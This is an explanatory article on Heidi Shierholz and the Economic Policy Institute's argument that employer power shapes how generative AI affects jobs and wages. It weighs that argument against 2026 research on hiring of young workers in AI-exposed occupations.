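# Heidi Shierholz and the Economic Policy Institute on generative AI, jobs and labor policy

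## Who is Heidi Shierholz, and what has she said about AI and work?

Heidi Shierholz is an American labor economist and the president of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to the US labor movement. She studies unemployment, wages and unions, and is involved in the debate about generative AI mainly through the institute she runs. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, code, images or other content on request. Much of the AI that came before them did narrow or repetitive jobs, such as recommending films. Chicago Booth's *Digital workers* explains that generative tools find patterns in huge bodies of data and use them to make new material, which is why screenwriters and other white-collar workers began to worry about automation.

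EPI's economists do not expect generative AI to cause mass unemployment. They think its effect on workers depends mostly on employer power, meaning an employer's ability to pay less than a competitive labor market would require. Shierholz argued in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT came out, that technology was getting too much of the blame for unequal pay. Her own remarks on AI are much harder to find, and her colleagues wrote the institute's main papers on it, so readers have to infer her views partly from her older research and her general explanations of wages.

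### Career

Shierholz earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Grinnell College, a master's in statistics from Iowa State University and, in 2005, a doctorate in economics from the University of Michigan. She then taught at the University of Toronto for two years. In 2007 Lawrence Mishel, then president of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), recruited her to the institute, according to her EPI biography. The Great Recession began at the end of that year, and she spent much of her first stint at EPI working on unemployment policy and the slow recovery. She also co-wrote two editions of *The State of Working America*, EPI's flagship volume of data on jobs, pay and incomes.

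Shierholz was chief economist of the US Department of Labor under President Obama from August 2014 to January 2017, and worked there on new rules to guarantee overtime pay to millions of workers. She returned to EPI in 2017 as policy director. In September 2021 the board made her EPI's fourth president, after Thea Lee left for a post in the Biden administration. Her biography lists seven areas of expertise, including wage inequality, unemployment insurance, the minimum wage and overtime, but not technology.

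### What kind of institute EPI is

Six economists and writers founded EPI in 1986, including Ray Marshall, who had been President Carter's labor secretary, and Robert Reich, who later held the same post under President Clinton. Eight unions, including the autoworkers, the steelworkers and the service employees, pledged money for the first five years. By EPI's own figures, unions supplied about 29% of its funding between 2005 and 2009 and foundations about 53%. It is a small organization, with revenue of $11.9 million in 2024. EPI's leaders have also had ties to unions. According to EPI's announcement of Shierholz's appointment as president, the interim chair of its board was Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Thea Lee had also been a longtime AFL-CIO official.

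EPI describes itself as nonpartisan, while journalists usually call it left-leaning or pro-union. Both descriptions are fair, since a think tank can have firm views and still stay out of party politics.

These ties don't make EPI's numbers wrong. It works largely from public statistics, so a skeptic can download the same data and repeat the calculations. The ties matter more for which questions EPI asks and which remedies it favors. It is unlikely to publish a finding that collective bargaining (negotiation of pay and conditions between an employer and a union acting for its workers) does workers no good, so readers would have to look elsewhere for one. Funders often get their way by paying for conclusions that happen to suit them. In the 1980s, for example, the Tobacco Institute, a trade group for cigarette makers, gave EPI money to oppose excise taxes on tobacco. Such taxes do fall hardest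 on people with low incomes, so EPI could make the case without giving up anything it believed.

The AFL-CIO has campaigned for laws aimed specifically at AI, while EPI's staff have warned policymakers against giving the technology too much attention, so EPI is not just repeating its funders' position. But its advice on AI still ends in a call for stronger unions, which it was recommending long before ChatGPT was released.

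### The view she brought to the presidency

On her appointment, Shierholz said that rising inequality, stagnant wages for most workers and a widening Black–white wage gap "are not 'natural' phenomena". She blamed deliberate policy choices that had shifted power from workers to the wealthy. Shierholz was rejecting the common view that impersonal forces, such as new technology or foreign competition, determine pay and that governments can do little except help people adapt.

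Shierholz gave her clearest explanation of how pay is set in written evidence to Congress in February 2025, *Testimony prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives Full Committee on Education*. She argued that pay depends on a worker's other options. When unemployment is low and openings are plentiful, workers can leave for other jobs, so employers have to offer more to hire and keep them. When jobs are scarce, workers can't credibly threaten to leave. Government policy also affects pay. Public spending affects how many jobs there are, labor law affects whether workers can organize, and wage rules set a floor under pay.

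Failing to update labor standards is also a policy choice. The federal minimum wage was still $7.25 an hour when she testified, because a bill to raise it to $17 had failed in Congress. Salaried workers with some supervisory duties had no guarantee of overtime pay if they earned more than $35,568 a year, a threshold the government had not properly updated for decades. A new rule would have raised it to $58,656 in January 2025, but the courts blocked it.

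Her main evidence is the growth in low pay after the pandemic. Adjusted for inflation, wages for workers at the 10th percentile, who earn less than 90% of the workforce, did not grow between 1979 and 2007. They grew by 0.7% a year between 2007 and 2019, and by 3.4% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than at any other point in the wage distribution. Wages at the 90th percentile grew by 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.3% a year over the same three periods. She gave much of the credit for the recent growth in low pay to the American Rescue Plan, the $1.9 trillion stimulus of March 2021. In her account, it brought the economy back close to full employment, where nearly everyone who wants work can find it and employers must compete for workers.

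I think this is good evidence for part of what she believes. Computers kept spreading after 2019, so anyone who blames technology for the earlier stagnation has to explain why low wages then rose so fast. But five years is a short period, and these years were unusual, because many people left low-paid service jobs and employers had to offer more to get them back. She also denies that the stimulus caused the inflation of 2021 and 2022, pointing out that prices jumped in every advanced economy, but many economists think it was partly to blame. The figures suggest that a tight labor market raises low wages, but they cannot show that the earlier stagnation was "deliberate".

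Her position on technology goes back to *Don't Blame the Robots*, a 2013 paper she published with Mishel and the economist John Schmitt. Many economists then held that computers had taken over routine work in the middle of the pay scale, leaving jobs at the top and the bottom, and that this "job polarization" explained why wages had become so unequal. The paper found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking as a share of employment since the 1950s, both when wage inequality was rising and when it was not. In the 2000s low-wage occupations grew as a share of employment and high-wage ones did not, yet the best-paid workers kept pulling further ahead. Much of the growth in inequality was between people in the same occupation, which a shift of jobs between occupations cannot explain. The three authors concluded that the technological story did not explain the wage data. Their findings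 seriously weakened the polarization account, but did less to undermine the broader idea that technology affects pay, since software can also widen the pay gap between two people with the same job title. The paper is also not evidence about generative AI, which did not exist in anything like its present form in 2013.

### Her own statements since 2023

Shierholz does not appear to have written anything long about generative AI. The thirty latest items on her Economic Policy Institute page run from the autumn of 2023 into 2026, which is most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, and none has AI in its title. They deal with overtime, union membership, immigration, the federal budget and noncompete agreements (contracts that stop workers from leaving for a rival firm). She is a frequent guest on radio and television and may well have answered questions about AI there, but it has plainly not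 been one of her main subjects.

The earliest of the thirty is *The impact of the wave of strike activity*, an op-ed published in the Financial Times in early October 2023. Shierholz objected that much of the press had treated President Biden's and Donald Trump's recent trips to Michigan, during the autoworkers' strike, as equivalent bids for union votes. Biden had joined a picket line, while Trump had gone at the invitation of a non-union company's management. She argued more broadly that a revived labor movement could make the economy fairer for decades. She opened with the autoworkers, although Hollywood's screenwriters also struck that year and demanded limits on generative AI.

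On February 26, 2025, Shierholz testified before the Republican-led House Committee on Education and Workforce. The other witnesses were the head of the hotel industry's trade association, a lawyer for small businesses and William Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The committee's transcript, *Unleashing America's Workforce and Strengthening Our Economy* (2025), is the fullest record of how she argues when answering other people's questions. She opened by attacking the House budget, which she said would cut health coverage and food assistance to pay for tax cuts for the rich. A dozen Democrats then questioned her, mostly about layoffs of federal workers, Medicaid, workplace safety and the president's firing of a member of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects the right to organize. AI did not come up in any of those exchanges.

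Some of her answers do help in guessing how she would approach it. Representative Mark DeSaulnier of California asked whether any research showed that a completely free market works. "Nope, it does not," she said, adding that economists had thought the free-market approach was a reasonable model until the evidence turned against it. She preferred getting money to people who have to spend it, because their spending creates economic activity. Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked whether workers who bargain through a union earn more than those in the same industry who don't. She said they do, even when researchers compare people who do the same work and have similar characteristics. When Representative Joe Courtney of Connecticut suggested that rising costs and layoffs together looked like a formula for stagflation, she said the signs were worrying, but she wanted more data to be sure they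 were a trend and not a blip.

The hearing came closest to the question AI raises when Beach argued that deregulation leads firms to invest in new equipment, which raises productivity, the output of an average hour of work. "When productivity rises, then their wages rise," he told the committee. Shierholz argued in her written testimony that wages rise when employers have to compete for workers. Neither applied this to AI, but their disagreement is largely the same there. Suppose a new tool lets an insurance clerk process twice as many claims. On Beach's account, the clerk's pay should go up more or less automatically. On Shierholz's, it goes up if the employer is afraid of losing the clerk or if a union can bargain for a share, and otherwise the company may keep the gain.

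Her more recent writing is still about pay and unions. It includes an article, *The missing piece in the affordability debate: Higher paychecks*, and a 2026 report on the rise in union membership in 2025.

### Who speaks for EPI on AI

Josh Bivens, chief economist at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), and Ben Zipperer, a senior economist there, wrote the March 2024 report that sets out EPI's economic case on AI. They also presented that case in an EPI webinar on May 7, 2026, in conversation with Samantha Sanders, EPI's director of government and advocacy (Economic Policy Institute, 2026).

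Celine McNicholas, a lawyer who has served as EPI's policy director and general counsel, handles the legislative side. She co-wrote a report on what Congress should do, which EPI announced in the press release *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower workers*. In the release, she argued that policymakers would serve workers poorly if they were to "focus disproportionate amounts of attention on AI deployment" and neglect older reforms. She wanted workers to have more power in general, including worker voice, which is the ability, usually through a union, to influence decisions at work such as how technology is used. EPI used the same statement from her when it issued joint proposals with three other progressive groups in *Worker-centered policy recommendations in an era of AI*. Neither release quotes Shierholz.

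Shierholz leads the institute that published all this, and it fits what she has argued since 2013, so it is reasonable to assume she stands behind it. The wording and detailed claims are her colleagues'. Some of them have worked with her for a long time. Bivens and Mishel wrote the 2012 edition of *The State of Working America* with her and Elise Gould, an EPI economist. Gould writes much of the institute's commentary on newly released job and wage figures, where any effect of AI on pay would have to appear.

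## Why does EPI say employer power matters more than AI?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that AI is unlikely to directly threaten American workers' jobs or pay and could raise their living standards. Like Shierholz, they blame decades of high unemployment and slow wage growth on policy choices that weakened workers. They say blaming technology gives supporters of those choices a "convenient alibi".

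The report bases its argument about the number of jobs on a theory of spending and its argument about pay on a theory of bargaining, and it draws on Shierholz's work for both. It cites a 2014 paper by Shierholz and Bivens as evidence that weak spending, not workers' skills, kept long-term unemployment high after the Great Recession. On pay, it cites *Don't Blame the Robots*.

### Why lost jobs need not mean fewer jobs

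Bivens and Zipperer argue that if AI lets 80 people do the work of 100, whether the other 20 find work depends on aggregate demand, the total spending of households, businesses and governments. Unemployment rises when that spending falls short of potential output, which is roughly what the economy could produce if nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. They give the example of a hotel with rooms and staff for 50 parties. If only 45 parties come, five rooms stand empty and the hotel needs fewer staff.

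Better technology increases how much the economy can produce, so it can cause unemployment if spending doesn't rise too. But governments can raise spending through their budgets, and the Federal Reserve can encourage it by cutting interest rates. If AI lets the economy produce 2% more and people buy 2% more, the same number of workers can stay employed, though not all in the same jobs.

The Economic Policy Institute report uses 2018 estimates by economists David Autor and Anna Salomons as evidence of where the new jobs come from. When productivity in one industry rises by 1%, employment there falls by about 0.1%, because lower prices bring in some new customers but not enough to keep every worker busy. People then spend the extra income elsewhere, which creates almost as many jobs as the industry lost. Other firms also expand because their supplies get cheaper, as when an accountant buys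 a cheaper computer, and they add nearly twice as many jobs as the industry lost. Bivens and Zipperer call these numbers very rough. The estimates are also averages over past technologies, and generative AI may affect law, software and accounting at once, which would leave fewer unaffected industries to hire displaced workers.

The two authors then examine past recessions. As the economy entered the five downturns that began between 1980 and 2007, growth in actual output dropped by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in potential output slowed by only 0.4 points. A sudden leap in technology would have made potential output grow faster, so they conclude that the cause must have been a fall in spending. They are right about those recessions, but their test is easier to pass than it looks, because the Congressional Budget Office estimates potential output from smoothed trends,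 which were never likely to show a sudden leap.

They also compare the 12 business cycles since the Second World War, and find that fast productivity growth has tended to go with low unemployment. Between 1948 and 1953, productivity grew by 4.1% a year and unemployment averaged 4.2%. In the cycle that began in 1973, the figures were 1.2% and 6.7%. They accept in a footnote that causation may partly run the other way, since firms have more reason to buy labor-saving equipment when workers are scarce. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that faster productivity growth must put people out of work.

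Bivens and Zipperer expected AI to add at most about one percentage point to annual productivity growth, raising it from 1.5% to 2.5%, an ordinary rate for the decades after World War II. They lowered a 1.5-point forecast by the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani because AI will replace some other technologies and may spread slowly. Even an extra 2.5 points would only return productivity growth to its 1948–1953 pace.

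EPI's best example is the late 1990s. The internet and online shopping were spreading, often at the expense of ordinary shops, and productivity growth averaged 2.4% a year over the 1990s business cycle, up from 1.7% in the previous one. Yet unemployment fell to about 4% by 2000, and most workers got real raises. By the end of 1999, output was about 2% above the official estimate of potential, so demand for workers was strong. Bivens and Zipperer found waves of public worry about technology and jobs in the early 1980s, the early 2000s, the 2010s and the 2020s, but none in the late 1990s, when technology was changing the economy fastest.

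The example shows that rapid technological change and a good labor market can go together. It does not show that governments know how to produce this combination, because part of the spending came from a stock market bubble that soon burst. Today's spending may also depend partly on a bubble. According to the Economic Policy Institute's notes on its May 2026 webinar, data center construction and spending by people whose shares were rising in value together accounted for about half of US growth in 2025. In an undated set of slides, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens estimates that unemployment would be under upward pressure without this spending. If it collapsed, he would respond with measures to boost demand, as in any other recession. In *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else*, published by the institute on November 17, 2026, he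 called AI spending the economy's only real source of strength and said its benefits were going to a narrow group. So in the short run, the end of the AI investment boom may threaten jobs more than the software's capabilities do.

The weakest part of the argument is that it depends on policymakers keeping demand high. They can do this. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in December 2020 to below 4% a year later, after Congress passed two large spending packages. But Bivens and Zipperer believe governments left unemployment too high for much of the past four decades, so governments would have to do better than usual if AI displaced many workers. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that even then, some workers, especially older ones, might never find a job as good as the one they lost.

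### Two ways of explaining pay

In the competitive model of the labor market, neither workers nor employers have any power over pay. A firm that offers less than the going rate can't find staff, and it has no reason to offer more. Supply and demand set wages and employment, so when one group's pay rises faster than everyone else's, economists look for a change in the supply of those workers or the demand for them. Technology is an obvious candidate. If computers make college graduates more useful, employers will want more graduates and fewer other workers, and the pay gap will widen. Economists call this skill-biased technological change.

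Bivens and Zipperer object that nobody observes this shift in demand directly. Researchers infer it from the number of graduates and their relative pay by assuming that the market is competitive. The timing is also wrong. On EPI's figures, graduates earned about 35% more than otherwise similar workers in 1979, about 63% more in 2000 and about 67% more in 2023, so the gap barely grew over two decades in which computers spread through almost every workplace. Slower growth in the number of graduates explains much of the increase before 2000. This is a good argument against blaming computers for recent inequality, but a poor guide to generative AI, which can do some of the work that graduates used to do.

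The alternative is a model in which employers have power. The economist Alan Manning set out an influential version in 2003. Changing jobs can mean weeks of applications, a longer commute, new child care, a different health plan and the loss of friends at work. Together, these obstacles let an employer pay somewhat less than workers are worth without losing them all. Economists call this monopsony, even when a town has more than one employer. In this model, employment can stay the same across a range of wages, which would explain why many studies find that a higher minimum wage eliminates few or no jobs.

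In the textbook version of this model, the wage equals the value of a worker's marginal output (what one more hour of work adds) times e/(1+e), where e measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. If e is 4, an employer that cuts pay by 1% ends up with about 4% fewer workers. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from EPI.

| Situation | Value of an hour's output | e | Hourly pay |
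|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30 | 4 | $24.00 |
| AI raises output | $36 | 4 | $28.80 |
| AI raises output and workers find it harder to leave | $36 | 2 | $24.00 |

The formula comes from the cost of hiring. To attract one more worker, the firm has to raise pay a little for everyone already there too. At a wage of $24 and an e of 4, an extra hour of work costs the firm $30. The hour is worth $30 to the firm, so it stops hiring.

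If AI raises output by 20% and nothing else changes, pay also rises by 20%, even though the employer is as powerful as before. Constant employer power keeps pay low but does not stop it from growing. EPI's explanation for why pay has lagged behind productivity for decades therefore works only if employer power has increased, which is why the decline of unions and the falling value of the minimum wage matter so much to its case.

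Pay stays at $24 in the last row because workers find it harder to leave their jobs. If noncompete agreements or a weak economy are the reason, EPI is right to blame employer power. But AI could also make it harder to leave, for example by reducing the number of openings at other firms. AI would then be adding to employer power, and it would make little sense to ask which one mattered more.

Bivens and Zipperer describe a similar effect using a 1985 model by the economist Samuel Bowles. In the model, employers pay for hours but need effort, which they can get by watching workers closely or by paying them so well that they are afraid to lose the job. If new technology makes watching cheaper, firms will do more of it and can pay less. Algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, could hold down wages in this way without replacing anyone.

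The report's example is the "black box" in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed it to check that drivers were getting enough rest, but its makers now market it as a way to pay drivers only while the cargo is moving. The same device could prove that a driver had spent six unpaid hours waiting at a port. Bivens and Zipperer conclude that the balance of power determines how firms use it, and they imagine that the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have kept it out of the cab in the 1950s.

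That may well be so, but today's drivers do not have a union as strong as the Teamsters of the 1950s. With the power they have now, cheap monitoring could leave them worse off, and banning it could raise their pay. Yet Bivens and Zipperer write that banning all progress on AI "would do nothing to improve workers' lot". Their own account of Bowles's model suggests otherwise. They have a good argument that stronger unions would help more than a ban, but it does not show that the technology makes no difference.

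### What EPI was saying in 2026

EPI's view had not changed much by 2026. In a press release that was online by November 2024, it called mass joblessness "highly unlikely" and said it had found no compelling evidence that AI was very different from earlier technologies. At the May 2026 webinar, its alarm level was still "pretty low – until proven otherwise", according to EPI's notes, which do not record who made each point. The speakers argued that technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who benefits. They said American institutions were already bad at sharing the gains before AI.

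The notes also show that EPI felt it was losing ground. Over the years, it had seen other economists come to accept that policy affects wages more than technology does: "the world has moved our way on this question – until AI".

The webinar's speakers were more precise than the 2024 report about what people might fear, which could be a lasting rise in total unemployment, a period in which unusually many people have to change jobs, or displaced workers finding new jobs only at much lower pay. Aggregate demand is a good answer to the fear of unemployment, but it does less for a translator whose next job pays half as much. The speakers thought the important question was how many workers AI would replace in particular occupations. They described direct studies of this as "fairly neutral" so far. In posts for the Economic Policy Institute that month, Gould and Joe Fast also doubted that AI was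 behind young graduates' troubles.

EPI has since published a page called *AI and the economy: Your questions, answered*, which its publications list places after an article dated September 1, 2026. Employer power is still central to the institute's work on AI. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief EPI produced with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, starts from the idea that workers need "countervailing power" as employers adopt the technology.

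### What if AI could do nearly everything?

In March 2024, Bivens and Zipperer wrote that "it's possible" AI might be the technology that finally harms most workers, but that there was no evidence of it yet. Most people then knew generative AI as a chatbot that answered one request at a time. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks, such as building software, with little supervision. AI's effects up to early 2024 are therefore weak evidence of what it will do next. EPI's speakers must have known about agents by May 2026, and they stayed calm, but they were still relying mainly on the record of earlier technologies.

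The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, calls those on the other side of this debate "the alarmed". They expect AI to replace human intellect in many fields as it gets better at carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. They think demand for labor could collapse across much of the economy within a few years.

The strongest objection to EPI comes from economic models in which AI can do nearly every task more cheaply than a person, and it does not depend on that timetable. If software can now do the work of the worker whose hour was worth $30 for only $5 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $5 for it. With an e of 4, the worker gets $4. Even if changing jobs became effortless and employer power disappeared, pay would rise only to $5.

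EPI's argument depends on an hour of human work remaining valuable, but under this objection that work would lose its value. Bargaining power can raise the share of the value a worker receives, but it can't do much if the value has collapsed. If a union won $15 an hour, the firm would have a reason to buy the software, unless the contract also stopped it from replacing people. Productivity statistics would not reveal the problem, because they measure average output per hour of work, which could rise sharply while the value of one more human hour fell.

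More spending would not necessarily help. If machines clean the rooms and run the front desk, the hotel can serve all 50 parties without hiring anyone. Displaced workers also could not rely on other industries to hire them, as they did in Autor and Salomons's data, because AI could do most of the work there too.

There are two good replies to this objection, though neither comes from EPI. The first is that computing power is limited, so firms would use it where it was most valuable and might leave other tasks to people. This could preserve many jobs, but wages would still tend to fall as computing got cheaper. The second is that AI that could do "nearly every task" might still leave a few essential jobs to people. If the work around those jobs became cheap and plentiful, their pay could rise a lot. How well workers did would then depend on how many such jobs there were and how many people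 could do them. The objection is sound if its assumption holds, but nobody knows how close AI will come to meeting it.

A milder version does not require near-complete automation. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They stress that AI's effects are highly uncertain, and they don't predict any one outcome. But they take seriously the possibility that AI will shift income from workers to owners, whereas Bivens and Zipperer hold that technology in itself is "largely neutral" in how it distributes growth.

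In a webinar, EPI briefly discussed what to do if AI did cause unprecedented job losses and made labor much less valuable. EPI said that whoever owned the AI, or the businesses it made more productive, would gain while everyone else lost, so "ownership has to be redistributed". This is a large concession, because it means bargaining over wages would no longer be enough. It still fits EPI's broader belief that political choices determine who gains from technology, since governments can change who owns things.

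EPI wants to treat AI as an ordinary technology until someone proves otherwise, which could mean acting too late. Strikes work because employers need their workers back. If AI removed that need, workers would have lost much of their leverage by the time anyone proved that AI was different, and they would have to win a share of the ownership through politics alone.

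## Has AI cost jobs or lowered wages so far?

By the autumn of 2026, AI had not cost the United States enough jobs to show up clearly in the national totals. But people in their early twenties have had a harder time finding office work. Several studies find that, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers have hired fewer of them into jobs that AI can do, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. There is less evidence on pay, and it is mixed.

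Most of this research relies on AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. A high score doesn't mean that any jobs have been lost, so researchers have to check whether exposed occupations have done worse than others, and whether something other than AI could explain the difference.

### EPI's own test

Elise Gould and Joe Fast looked for signs of AI's effects on the job market for new graduates in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, a series of posts from May 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 27 whose highest degree was a bachelor's. They measured exposure to AI with a score that Yale researchers had made by combining several competing measures. The average occupation scores zero. Young graduates averaged 1.00, while young workers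 without a degree averaged -0.61.

Gould and Fast reasoned that if AI were behind the weak job market, the graduates should have done worse than the other group. But unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two or three years.

Gould and Fast also looked at industries in a post for the Economic Policy Institute a day earlier. Employment in the information sector, which includes software publishing, had fallen by 8.5% since 2023. But the sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates, and it had grown so fast after 2019 that employment was still only 2% below its 2019 level. They put most of the blame on a general slump in hiring. Between 2023 and 2026, the national hires rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, to levels last seen in 2013 and 2014. Workers were also staying in their jobs, which left fewer openings for newcomers.

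Comparing young graduates with other young workers is a sensible way to set aside whatever hurts both groups equally. If AI had put huge numbers of graduates out of work without affecting anyone else, the comparison would probably have revealed it. But it could easily miss a smaller effect, because it assumes that unemployment in the two groups would have moved together without AI. Gould and Fast's own figures are a reason to doubt this, since hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, where young people without degrees are about twice as likely to work as young graduates. A slump in restaurants could have raised unemployment among those without degrees while AI raised it among graduates.

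AI can also affect people without degrees, the less exposed group. Many of them work as secretaries or customer service representatives, which are among the most exposed jobs. And a graduate who can't find office work may take a restaurant job that someone without a degree would otherwise have had. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, even if AI had directly affected only one.

Gould and Fast also point out that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly since 2023. But their categories are very broad. The professional category includes both nurses and programmers, so growth in nursing could hide a fall in programming.

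### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and followed employment in each age group.

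Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, so the three economists report no sign of widespread job losses.

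The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them any faster than before. This matters for Gould and Fast's explanation because the national hiring survey they used doesn't record workers' ages, so it can't show whether employers cut back more on some young workers than on others. The payroll records can, and they show a gap opening after 2022 between exposed and less exposed jobs. A general slump might have caused some of that gap by itself, since people tend to enter exposed occupations after college and so depend heavily on new hiring at that age. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

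Atkinson and Yamco, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a milder version of the same thing in the survey that EPI uses. Their paper, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, divides occupations into thirds by exposure. The share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. It fell because fewer young people were going straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, as many graduates do, and not because of layoffs. Even if every lost job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

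Atkinson and Yamco also explain why unemployment rates by occupation can miss harm to workers. The survey records an unemployed person's last job, so a computer science graduate who has worked only in a café and never finds a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Gould and Fast avoid this problem by grouping people by education, but many other reassuring comparisons don't.

In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found similar results using government records that match workers to their employers. In the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Employment in less exposed industries was stable.

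Another Census study, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), tracks graduates by major, so it includes people who never enter the occupation they trained for. It scores each major by how exposed its graduates' usual jobs are to AI, then compares graduates before and after late 2022. According to the Census Bureau's summary, employment among new graduates with the most exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points, and some of those who did find work had moved into lower-paying sectors. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the same shift, with graduates taking jobs in shops and restaurants. EPI's comparison is most likely to miss these graduates because they have jobs and so don't count as unemployed.

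### How much of this is AI?

The payroll study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap, and its three authors say so. They tested several other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in percentage points |
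|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes by far the biggest difference. It halves the gap, and the 8-point figure in the last row is too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

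Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and a return to normal explains their decline up to November 2022, by which time the gap was roughly back at its 2018 and 2019 level. It doesn't explain why exposed jobs then fell about another 17 points behind over more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling.

The most serious doubt is whether ADP's customers resemble the rest of the country. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large Census survey, and the survey figure could plausibly be zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.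 Tucker's results make it hard to dismiss the decline as a quirk of one payroll company, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to apply to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argues that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the reason. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Managers find it harder to train new hires remotely, so they prefer people who already know the job. The payroll study finds a much smaller role for remote work, as the table shows. If Deming is right, EPI is correct to doubt that AI is to blame, but its own explanation, a general slump in hiring, would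 be incomplete.

One result favors AI over the other explanations. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its AI system, Claude, to hand over tasks or to get help with them. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where people mostly wanted help. Interest rates, education and remote work don't obviously explain that difference.

EPI's position got its best support in September 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) ran a more formal version of Gould and Fast's comparison with data up to August. They focused on summer, when new graduates start looking for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two points higher than in the rest of the year. They found no spike in the summer of 2026. Graduates aged 22 to 25 did not do significantly worse than older graduates or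 young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. They did find some sign that unemployment had risen more where remote work was common. Their baseline was the previous four years, so it would already include any harm that had built up gradually since 2023.

Other assessments from 2026 also disagree. The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked the mix of occupations since its first report in 2025, which Brookings summarized as showing broad stability. Its analysis of October 14, 2026 still found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found faster employment growth in exposed sectors up to 2024. But Smith (2026), in *AI plays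 a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concluded for the Dallas Fed that AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, falls between these positions. It puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and suggests that AI may be creating "pockets of disruption" that national figures hide.

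These findings conflict less than they seem to, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large drop in their hiring barely changes the total. EPI is right that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but Gould and Fast go too far in treating similar unemployment rates as strong evidence that AI isn't hurting new graduates in particular. AI probably accounts for some of the decline in hiring, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the data and on how researchers handle education.

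### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

At the Economic Policy Institute's webinar in May 2026, the speakers suspected some companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. An executive who has hired too many people would understandably prefer to blame new technology. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has good reason to promote AI's abilities, as saying that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting.

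The data mostly support this suspicion. Neither the payroll study nor the Dallas Fed found that young workers in exposed jobs were losing those jobs more often. A study by Hyman and colleagues is at least one exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

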